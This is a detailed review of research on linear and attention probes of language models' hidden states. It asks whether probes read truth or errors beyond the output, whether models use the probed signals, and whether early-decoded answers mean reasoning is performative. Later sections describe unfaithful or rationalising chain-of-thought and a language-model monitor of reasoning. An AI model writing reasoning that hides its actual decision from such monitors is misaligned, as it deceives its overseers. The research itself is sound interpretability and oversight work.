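Similarly, in the reranking test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a selector that used only the form of the answers did about as well as the probe. With unparseable answers excluded from the pool, the 95% interval for the probe's lead was −6 to 25 percentage points.

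The paper also tested a probe on the first 48 tokens of two answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The probe identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with 72% for DeBERTa, a text classifier fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens. The hidden states were more useful for deciding which finished answers to trust. Among the 70% of answers that scored highest, 92.6% were correct when the score included hidden states and 88.4% when it used only surface features.

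A stricter test gives the baseline all the visible information and trains it as carefully as the probe. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran this test on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. Their baseline combined the answer, the form and content of the text, the prompt, the model's token scores, and its consistency across repeated samples. They then added a linear probe's score to the baseline and measured how much the AUC for detecting errors rose.

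On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, it rose by 0.029 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full reply, but the 95% interval (0.026 to 0.052) was still well above zero. Undertrained baselines caused false gains in the image-classifier audit, but they are unlikely to explain these gains because every predictor here was a regularised logistic regression. Some information about errors therefore seems easier to get from hidden states than from anything visible.

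The second task asked the models to recall identifiers from catalogues of attack techniques and software weaknesses. A reply counted as wrong if it contained an invented identifier. The probes did better here than on multiple choice, but a high score alone is little evidence that we need a probe, and these added at most 0.004 to the baseline. For Qwen, the identifier the model had written was enough by itself to give an AUC of 0.983. The same identifiers could appear in training and test data, so a baseline could learn which ones were fake.

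*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with features of the prompt, including the question's category. Using hidden states to predict whether an answer would be correct improved accuracy by 2.4 points overall, which is within the experiment's noise, and reduced it by 2.5 points on questions about obscure subjects. The paper sensibly explains that a model's hidden states must encode whether to refuse because the model makes that decision, but the model may have no representation of correctness, which depends on how the answer relates to the world.

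### TruthfulQA and ordinary questions

How much a probe seems to add also depends on how researchers score the output. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common methods for multiple-choice questions. *Cloze* scoring appends each option to the question separately and compares the options' log-probabilities, so the model processes each option without the others in its context. *Lettered* scoring lists all the options together and takes the letter with the highest probability as the answer.

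*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with a baseline of cloze scoring adjusted for length. The probe averages the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers over 50 questions, then scores new answers by how far their hidden states lie in that direction. It beat the baseline by up to 32 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. The paper concludes that models contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect.

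Park and colleagues tested two similar models on the same benchmarks with lettered options, so their results allow a rough check:

| Model and benchmark | Cloze output | Lettered output | Armstrong's direction | Park's knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 46% | 85% | 59% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 48% | 91% | 80% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 29% | 57% | 80% | 76% |
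| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 40% | 59% | 81% | 80% |

The two studies used different prompts and test questions, so small differences between them aren't meaningful, but these are large. On ARC-Challenge, the internal direction scores well above cloze scoring but below the ordinary lettered output, by 11 points for Qwen and 26 for Llama. Its lead over cloze scoring therefore came from a poor way of asking the question, not from knowledge missing from the output. On TruthfulQA, switching from cloze to lettered answers also helps a lot, but both internal methods stay about 20 points ahead of the output.

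Armstrong and colleagues say the size of the gain depends on how well log-probability scoring already uses the model's knowledge. They describe that scoring as partly effective on factual questions and misleading on TruthfulQA.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found the same contrast with a different output score, P(True). Their internal score used the hidden state's distance from the average hidden state for right answers and from the average for wrong ones. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95 on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims, about the same as the internal score's 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, P(True) had an AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.93 for the internal score.

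A badly placed cut-off can't explain the AUC of 0.48, because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model confidently believes the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so its output scores measure that belief and not whether it is correct. That would explain why the output fails, but it makes the probe's success more puzzling, because it is unclear what the probe reads if the model believes the misconception.

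The hidden states may mark a claim as a popular myth even though the model goes on to repeat it. Or, as with Park's results, the probe may learn from its labels to avoid answers that sound like folklore. Transfer tests favour the second explanation. In Armstrong's three smaller models, a direction fitted to ARC-Challenge improved TruthfulQA accuracy by 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for one fitted to TruthfulQA itself. Cho's probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the ordinary question sets. They should have done better if they detected truth in general.

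Cho and colleagues ruled out some simple shortcuts. A probe that saw only the answer's length had an AUC of 0.54, and the full probe still reached 0.926 on paraphrases it had not seen. But a paraphrase of "nothing happens if you break a mirror" still denies a superstition, so this control can't rule out that the probe learned to favor denials. Fitting the same direction to the answers without their questions would be a better check. A fair comparison would also give the model the same help as the probe. The probe's fifty labelled examples show that popular answers are marked wrong on this benchmark, but the model produced its output scores without that information.

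### How far the objection reaches

The hidden-knowledge study by Gekhman and colleagues makes a much better comparison than one between the probe and the model's chosen answer. It compared how well the probe and three output scores, including P(True), ranked the answers to each question. Suppose a model is biased towards YES and gives the right answer a P(True) of 0.98 and a wrong one 0.95. A cut-off of 0.5 would accept both, but the study would count the ranking as correct. A bias that affects all answers to a question equally can't create a gap between the probe and the output scores, so the main finding of the all-YES experiment does not apply to this study.

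Biases that affect some answers more than others are another matter. The probability of generating an answer depends on how common the phrase is and how many other ways there are to say the same thing, and "Volvo Buses" may lose out to "BMW" partly for such reasons. Gekhman and colleagues adjusted for length. Another standard correction subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question:

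score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer)

This removes the advantage of phrases that are likely in any context. It might have narrowed the gap for the generation scores, but it would matter only if one of them then beat P(True), the strongest output score throughout.

The more serious imbalance is that the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the three output scores used no training labels. Gekhman's definition requires an internal score to beat every possible score based on the output probabilities, including a classifier trained on all three scores with the same labels. Nobody knows how well such a classifier would do here. It might close much of Llama's 14% gap. To do the same for Gemma's 57% gap, it would have to improve a great deal on P(True), which seems unlikely if the other two scores add little information to P(True).

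The same caution applies to answers that the models never generated. An answer can be absent from 1,000 samples and still get a high P(True) when someone proposes it. The model would then recognise an answer it had failed to generate, and its output scores would reflect that. Settling this would require knowing how many of the answers that the probe ranked first also ranked first by P(True).

There is less evidence on larger models and realistic tasks. The all-YES study tests models up to 8 billion parameters, and Cho's up to 14 billion. Researchers know exactly which answers are right for artificial arguments, grid paths and invented name-task pairs, but real questions often have ambiguous wording and wrong labels. Answering them is also rarely a choice between two tokens. When a model writes a paragraph, no single margin contains its verdict, so researchers have to decide which output scores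 to look at before they can check whether those scores hold the right answer.

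## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can pick up information from any direction in a hidden state, but the model's later layers respond to only some of those directions. Suppose a state has two entries, and both are 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If the later layers ignore the second entry, a probe that reads only that entry will always be right, but changing the entry will never affect the output.

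Training can produce such unused signals because a hidden state helps predict later tokens as well as the next one. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data where true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model quickly memorised individual facts, and much later learned to separate true from false along a direction, which made its predictions of later tokens more accurate. A truth signal learned this way could help predict the next sentence without determining whether the model answers YES to the current question.

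To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. They can remove a direction (ablation), add one (steering), or copy part of a state from one run of the model into another (activation patching). If the model uses the signal, removing it should degrade the output more than removing random directions would, and copying it from another prompt should move the output towards that prompt's answer.

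### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of removing information from BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and projected the probe's directions out of BERT's final hidden states. They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the remaining states. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

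| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
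| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probes found phrase boundaries quite well, but removing that information did not lower BERT's word-prediction accuracy. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. When the researchers gave BERT the correct part-of-speech labels and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered fully, so the loss came from the missing part-of-speech information. The last row is much weaker evidence, because BERT's states have 768 entries and removing any 738 directions leaves very little information for predicting words.

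"Unused" here means unused at one layer and for one task. BERT's input included the words it was predicting, so phrase boundaries were of little use. When the researchers hid those words, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point, and the effect was larger in the middle layers than at the end. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and a later layer sometimes recovered the property after the researchers had removed it from an earlier one.

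### Pushing along a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used steering to test whether Llama 2 models use a truth signal. They gave the models two labelled examples followed by a new statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and measured P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for the next token. They then added a probe's direction to the hidden states near the end of the statement, where earlier patching experiments had found states that influenced the answer. The effect is

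effect = (difference after steering − difference for false statements) / (difference for true statements − difference for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones. A corresponding formula measures the effect of steering from true to false.

Marks and Tegmark fitted the probes on other datasets, such as statements about which country a city is in. They compared logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, with taking the difference between the model's average internal state on true statements and its average on false ones.

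| Probe's training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
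| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model the difference of means was far better for steering. The best direction for reading a property can differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose, for example, that making a statement true moves the hidden state by (1, 0), and that an unrelated feature, such as the topic, moves it by (1, 1). A good classifier has to ignore the topic, so it reads the direction (1, −1). Adding (0.5, −0.5) raises its score exactly as much as making the statement true would. But that push equals (1, 0) minus half of (1, 1), so it also changes the topic, and the later layers may respond to that.

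The probes in the last two rows learned to separate likely from unlikely text that made no factual claims, and they did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. Yet their difference of means steered the 13B model fairly well. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish statements. The correlation is −0.89 for the negated versions, so steering on those would have been a better test of whether the models respond to truth or to likelihood.

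### Choosing an option and finding its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to choose an option and output its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* presents evidence that models do this in two stages. The researchers studied Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B on 2,365 school science questions and 100 trivial questions in which the prompt says an object is white and asks for its color.

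From the middle layers onwards, a probe trained on the newline after each option predicted well whether that option was right. A probe trained on the science questions also picked the right option on every color question in the middle and late layers, so it had learned more than the wording of science answers.

A second probe could already predict the model's choice among the four options at the newline after the last option, before the request for an answer. At the tokens of "Answer: (", the choice was readable only in late layers.

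In ordinary prompts, option A always comes first, so a probe that outputs "A" may be reading either the letter or the position. To separate the two, the researchers shuffled the letters, left the option texts in place, and applied the same probes without retraining. At the newline after the last option, the probe still identified the position of the right text but no longer the right letter. Near the point where the model answers, it identified the right letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to select an option by its content and attach the letter later, which the paper calls *binding*.

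The researchers then used patching to test whether these signals affect the answer. Suppose "white" is correct and has the letter A. In an altered prompt it has the letter B, so the model answers B. They copied part of the hidden state from the original prompt into the altered one and measured how far this restored the logit for A:

faithfulness = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

The researchers first copied only the correctness probe's direction, at the newlines after the options. Copying from option A to option A gave the wrong color the score of the right one and restored 87% of the logit in Llama and 45% in Qwen. When they moved the option texts instead of the letters, copying restored 75% in Llama and 38% in Qwen. This is good evidence that the models use the correctness signal.

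Copying the score from "white" to "white" restored almost nothing or made things worse. The paper takes this as evidence that the signal belongs to the letter rather than the text. A simpler explanation is that "white" is correct in both prompts and should have about the same score in each, so copying the score changes little.

Copying the entire state from "white" to "white" restored the original letter, by 102% in Llama and 76% in Qwen. The state at the newline therefore probably also encodes the option's letter in a form that later layers can retrieve.

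By contrast, copying the winner probe's directions at the newline after the last option had a negligible effect, even though the winner was readable there. Copying them at the final bracket, just before the answer, had a large effect, sometimes above 100%. The readable winner at the end of the options may be a by-product, and later tokens may instead get their information from the newlines after the individual options. Copying a few directions at one position can't rule out that the model uses other directions there.

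If the two-stage account is right, an error can enter at several points. The model may score a wrong option highest, in which case a winner probe should read that option too. Or the model may select the right option and then output the wrong letter, perhaps because it favours certain letters. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) cites earlier work that traced part of this letter bias to particular attention heads. When the model outputs the wrong letter after selecting the right option, a probe at the end of the options would read the right answer and disagree with the output, but a probe at the final bracket would probably read the same wrong letter that the model outputs. The reversed ranking that Qwen3-4B produced with arbitrary answer symbols could be an error of this kind.

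The study shows where such errors could arise but doesn't measure how many of the models' mistakes arise there. It also doesn't determine how much of the known letter and position bias comes from binding and how much from lack of knowledge. The study used only one prompt format.

### Sixteen features of a truth probe

A probe's direction usually mixes many signals, and the model may use some of them and not others. A *sparse autoencoder* can help to separate them. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

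h ≈ Σ f_i d_i

Here d_i is the fixed direction of feature i, and f_i is how strongly the feature is active in this state. Most f_i are zero. If a probe has weights w, feature i contributes f_i (w · d_i) to the probe's score.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this to a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, using a dictionary of 16,384 features. The model judged factual statements as true or false under an instruction to answer falsely. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers removed sets of 16 features from the hidden state at the last prompt token and counted how often the answer changed:

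| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score (activation-aware) | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| 16 features that rank high for both the probe and the output | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| 16 features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.055 |
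| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Alignment is a poor guide because it doesn't measure whether a feature is active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0 contributes nothing to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 10 contributes 3. The activation-aware selection uses both numbers, and only 3 of the 16 features it selected were also in the best-aligned set.

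The best-aligned features changed the probe's score about three times as much as the shared features but flipped only half as many answers, so part of what the probe reads has little effect on the output. But the paper's title suggests a wider gap than the results show, because a good part of what the probe read in this model did influence the answer. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, and the 16 features the probe relied on most flipped almost as many.

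In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%. It changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True. The researchers see this imbalance as a sign that the features have a causal role. But it is partly explained by the model's original answers, 710 of which were True, leaving few False answers to change. The removal flipped 12% of the True answers and 4% of the False ones.

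*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper separation in Gemma 2 2B, using a similar dictionary for the model's MLP layers. In prompts with toxic language, removing features that mattered only for the toxicity probe lowered its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing features that mattered only for the next token changed it every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. This separation is not very surprising, because the next token in such a passage is usually not a judgment of whether the passage is toxic. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing features that mattered only for the probe changed the next token in 25% of cases. Removing features that mattered for both the probe and the next token changed the token in 67% of cases and reduced the probe's score to nearly zero.

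### The right value on error trials

The most relevant disagreements are those in which a probe finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. They use the term *procedural hallucination* for a model's failure to report a value given plainly in its prompt. In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and then KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and asks for KEY1. In a harder task, the prompt gives the same key several values in turn and asks for the first.

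The researchers distinguish *gating errors*, where the model's next token isn't one of the roughly 50 candidate values, from *binding errors*, where it is a candidate but the wrong one. They trained a linear probe on the final hidden state of Qwen2.5-3B to predict the right value, then tested it on binding errors in held-out trials, where chance accuracy was about 2%.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on binding errors |
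|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| One key, several values | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| One key, several values | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

In the first row, the probe found the right value at the last position in 73.9% of the failures. The value wasn't readable there for long, since a probe at a middle layer scored only 8.3%. In the other settings the probe missed the value more often than it found it, so "present but not used" describes only some of the errors. The filler was also designed to make errors likely, and repeated the wrong value 12 times.

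The paper expresses the idea as a ratio of two quantities of information about the right value V:

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

H is the final hidden state, and Y is the candidate with the highest logit. The ratio is low if H identifies V but Y doesn't. Since Y is only the top candidate, this can happen even if the logits of all 50 candidates still identify V.

To explain why the value wasn't used, the researchers paired each failing prompt with a successful one that had the same keys and values but random filler. They copied the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time from the successful run into the failing run, and measured how much this restored the right value's lead over its competitor. Copying the output of a late attention layer restored up to 18% of the lead in Qwen, 23% in Llama 3.2 3B and 36% in Gemma 2 2B. This suggests that attention had retrieved too little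 of the right value, or too much of the wrong one, in the failing runs.

Copying the last MLP layer's output from a successful run into a failing one lowered the right value's standing by 20% in Qwen and 19% in Gemma, and raised it by 7% in Llama. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that late MLPs corrupt the right answer, because the harmful output came from the successful run and so doesn't show that the MLP caused the error in the failing one. The drops would also appear if the last MLP dampens whichever candidate is ahead. In a successful run that is the right value, so copying the MLP's output into a failing run would push the right value down further.

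With 1,024 filler tokens, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model could evidently do the task when the value was nearby. But because the repetition supplies the value again at close range, we can't infer from the improvement what had happened to the distant copy.

### Successful steering without natural use

Changing a direction can change the answer even if the unmodified model does not use that direction. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first differs between two prompts, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is the same for both prompts. If the difference between the states is (2, 0), copying the whole state from one prompt to the other does not change the output, because the second entry stays the same. But copying only the part of the difference along the diagonal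 direction (1, 1) adds (1, 1) to the state, which raises the second entry by 1 and changes the output. The experiment has used a difference in the unread first entry to change the second entry, which did not vary between the prompts.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found this in a real model. Copying a single direction in one MLP layer shifted the researchers' measure of the output by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that provably can't affect the output reduced the shift to 13.5%. Copying the layer's whole activation shifted the measure by 8% the opposite way.

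Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example above, the rest of the difference is (1, −1), whose effect exactly cancels that of (1, 1).

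Tanyel and Ayvaz tested a method that trains a direction so that copying it produces the desired answer. On film reviews, copying one such direction in the final hidden state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole input. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of this excess came from the training, which kept rewarding larger effects, and it disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input. In earlier layers, the original method also found directions that changed the output at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

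In the multiple-choice study, the researchers moved the option texts and copied the model's internal state from letter to matching letter. In Llama, copying only the probe direction restored 75% of the logit, while copying the full state restored only 18%. They had trained the probe to predict correctness, not to change the output, so the training objective can't explain the difference. The rest of the copied state, which represented a different color, must have offset part of the probe direction's effect.

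Steering can cause more such effects than patching because the researcher also chooses the strength. A strong push, such as the one Park and colleagues used, can produce states that ordinary prompts never do. A stronger push also changes more than the intended concept, so *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions when their side effects are equal. To test whether a model uses a signal, it is safer to copy values that occur in real prompts and also report the effect of copying the whole state.

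### Failed interventions without idle information

Steering can also fail when the information matters to the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well concepts line up with the directions that a model's output layer reads. On a scale where good alignment is near 1, the concept "continent" reached 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts related to odd and even numbers stayed below 0.05, and steering them typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. A model may still represent such a concept in a nonlinear form that adding one vector can't change correctly.

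A more basic problem with removing a single direction is that the same information may remain elsewhere in the state. In the example at the start of this section, both entries of the state record whether a statement is true. A researcher who finds and deletes the second entry will see no change in the output, because the model uses the first. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) uses almost the same example and recommends training a new probe on the modified states after removing a direction. If the new probe succeeds, the information is still there, so the model's unchanged answers don't show that the model can do without it.

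Jiang ran this check on small transformers and other sequence models that tracked simple quantities, such as whether a string of bits had an odd number of ones or how deeply a sequence of brackets was nested. After Jiang removed one direction, new probes were within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Removing the direction reduced a transformer's accuracy on the bracket task by nearly a third, yet a new probe still read the depth perfectly. A large drop in the model's accuracy may only show that the model relied on one particular copy of the information or was sensitive to the damage, so it doesn't prove that the model needs the information.

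The conclusions changed when Jiang repeated the removal until linear probes did no better than chance, as Elazar and colleagues had done. Deleting all the directions that the repeated probes found eliminated 71% and 89% of the accuracy in the two pretrained models, while deleting equally many random directions eliminated less than 3%. Deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by only 0.02% in one of these models, so that test alone would have strongly suggested that the model didn't use the information.

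Removing the truth probe's direction from Gemma's states left about 82% of its answers unchanged. Those answers may not have depended on whether the statement was true, or the model may have used the same information from another direction. Distinguishing these explanations would require, as a first step, a new probe on the modified states.

A removal experiment can also miss the effect if it is run at the layer where the probe is most accurate. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, the probe was most accurate several layers after the layer where removing its direction did the most damage. The model may already have done most of the computation that uses a variable by the layer where that variable is easiest to read.

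## Does an answer decoded before or during reasoning show that the model has decided?

In most of the experiments so far, the model gave its answer within a few tokens of the state that the probe read. Many current models first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens before the final answer. If a probe at the end of the prompt, before any of this reasoning, predicts the model's final answer, the model may have already settled on that answer and written the reasoning to justify it. But the state may also hold only a first guess, which the model then checks in its reasoning and usually confirms. A probe in the middle of the reasoning may only pick up the option that the model is about to name.

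A probe's high accuracy in forecasting the final answer doesn't show that the model has already decided, because the probe may be reading a guess. Suppose a model's first guess at a four-option question is right 90% of the time, and its reasoning, which doesn't use the guess, is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the guess and the final answer match on about 86% of questions (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 / 3 = 0.857). A probe that reads the guess would correctly forecast the final answer 86% of the time, even though the guess had no influence on it.

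### Forecasting the answer before the reasoning

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, prompted Llama 3.1 8B to explain its thinking and then answer. They trained a linear probe on the layer 18 (of 32) hidden state at the last prompt token to predict the answer the model would give after its explanation. The probe beat chance on all eight multiple-choice datasets. Its accuracy was 88% on ARC, a set of school science questions, but poor on several others, including MMLU.

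To avoid acting on weak forecasts, they let the probe abstain. Their method comes from *conformal prediction*, a family of techniques that use held-out examples to control how often a classifier errs. They run the probe on a validation set and find the lowest confidence threshold q that satisfies

(correct forecasts with confidence ≥ q) / (all forecasts with confidence ≥ q) ≥ 0.9

For a new question, the probe's forecast replaces the chain of thought if its confidence is at least q. Otherwise, the model reasons as usual. Suppose that on 1,000 validation questions, the probe has a confidence of at least 0.6 on 700 and gets 602 of those right (86%), and has a confidence of at least 0.7 on 500 and gets 455 of those right (91%). If these are the only candidate thresholds, q is 0.7 because only that threshold reaches the required 90% accuracy, and the probe answers half the questions. If no threshold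 reaches 90%, the model reasons through every question.

Ashok and May describe the error of these forecasts as provably bounded, but the standard conformal guarantee covers how often the set of options that pass a threshold includes the right one across all questions. It doesn't cover how often a probe is right on the subset it answers. The 90% is better understood as a target met on the validation data, which should hold roughly for similar questions.

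Across 27 text classification datasets, the method reduced the computation needed to generate answers by 65% on average, though by only 4.7% on one of them. The largest loss of accuracy was 1.34 points, and average accuracy rose slightly. When Ashok and May trained and calibrated the probe on other datasets for the same kind of task, it saved 81% of the computation but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average.

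Accuracy held up partly because, when the probe failed to predict the model's final answer, that answer tended to be wrong anyway. Using the forecast then often replaced one wrong answer with another, or even with the right one. So the small loss of accuracy doesn't mean that the forecasts nearly always matched what the model would have said. The 27 datasets also include tasks that probably need little reasoning, such as judging whether a review is positive. Forecasts were slightly worse for prompts that led to longer responses.

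In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interpret forecasts like these as evidence of planning. They trained small nonlinear probes on prompt states to predict features of the whole response, such as which animal a story would feature or which option the model would choose after an explanation. They count a model as planning if the probe clearly beats chance, which is a weak test. A story prompt that mentions a pond makes a frog more likely than a camel, so a probe can beat chance by detecting the pond in the prompt state, even if the model has no plan for the story.

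They also applied the probes at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as the model outlining its response, attending to local details and then returning to the outline. But they had trained these probes on prompt states, so the dip may only mean that the same information takes a different form in the middle of a response.

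### Deciding whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Therefore I am. I Think* by training a separate probe for each position. They studied whether a model will call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. The models were Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, both trained to reason before acting, and the prompts came from the benchmarks When2Call and BFCL.

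Before the first token of reasoning, linear probes predicted the eventual choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUC dropped, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early probe and the probe at the end of the reasoning gave the same prediction more than 80% of the time.

When there are only two possible actions, chance accounts for much of an 80% agreement rate. If 57% of cases are tool calls, as in When2Call's correct labels, chance agreement is 51% and Cohen's kappa is only about 0.6. Much of the choice may also be predictable from the prompt. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools at all, and some BFCL prompts offer only tools that don't fit the request. A probe can do well on these by detecting that no suitable tool is available, whether or not the model has chosen an action.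 A text-only baseline would show how much of the AUC this accounts for.

Steering offers stronger evidence. The researchers added or subtracted the difference of means between states that led to a tool call and states that didn't, measured before the reasoning. They summarise the share of choices that flipped as 7% to 79%. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the rates were:

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
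|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices, so the effect seems specific to tool calls. But Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the tool-call vector to the prompt and to every token the model generated, so it could just as well have acted on the reasoning or the final choice as on an early decision. With Qwen's reasoning switched off, the flip rates at the same strength were only 18% and 29% on When2Call and 20% and 27% on BFCL. One wouldn't expect reasoning to make flips so much more common if the vector worked by overturning a decision made before the reasoning.

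In one example, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen explains that it can't play music. With steering, its reasoning leads it to set the volume to 100. Two language models classified how the steered reasoning differed from the original. They chose the same category in 58 cases where steering induced Qwen to call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of those, the category was invented support, such as made-up facts or intentions. The paper interprets this as rationalisation of a choice already made. But the steering vector was present while the model reasoned, so the bad reasoning may have caused the tool call.

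### Easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater*

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence from large models in *Reasoning Theater*, a study of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They call reasoning *performative* when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. To detect this, they cut the reasoning off at many points and compared three ways of finding the answer. The first was a probe trained to predict the model's final answer. The second was forced answering, where they ended the reasoning and made the model pick a letter at once. The third was a monitor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that identified which answer, if any, the text so far pointed to.

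An ordinary linear probe nearly failed. On R1's responses to MMLU questions, its accuracy averaged over all positions was 31.9%, where chance was about 28%. An *attention probe* reached 88.0%. Instead of reading one hidden state, it forms a weighted average of all the states so far and learns which ones to weight. In its simplest form,

a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ exp(q · h_s), and then p = softmax(W Σ a_t h_t + b)

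where h_t is the state at token t, q is a learned vector that picks out useful states, and the sums run over all tokens up to the cut. Suppose the model concludes at token 40 that B is right and then spends 200 tokens on checks. A linear probe at token 150 sees only the state there, while an attention probe can go back to token 40. The same kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, so the gain didn't come from memorising.

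The linear probe that failed had to use the same weights at every point in a long response. But linear probes fitted to one fixed position, such as the end of the prompt, worked well in the tool-calling study and on some of Ashok and May's datasets.

The attention probe's flexibility also makes it harder to tell what it reads. In the multiple-choice study from the last section, the model's state after each option indicated whether that option was right. An attention probe could combine this information from across the prompt and output the best option. It would be reading the model's assessment of the options, which isn't necessarily a decision.

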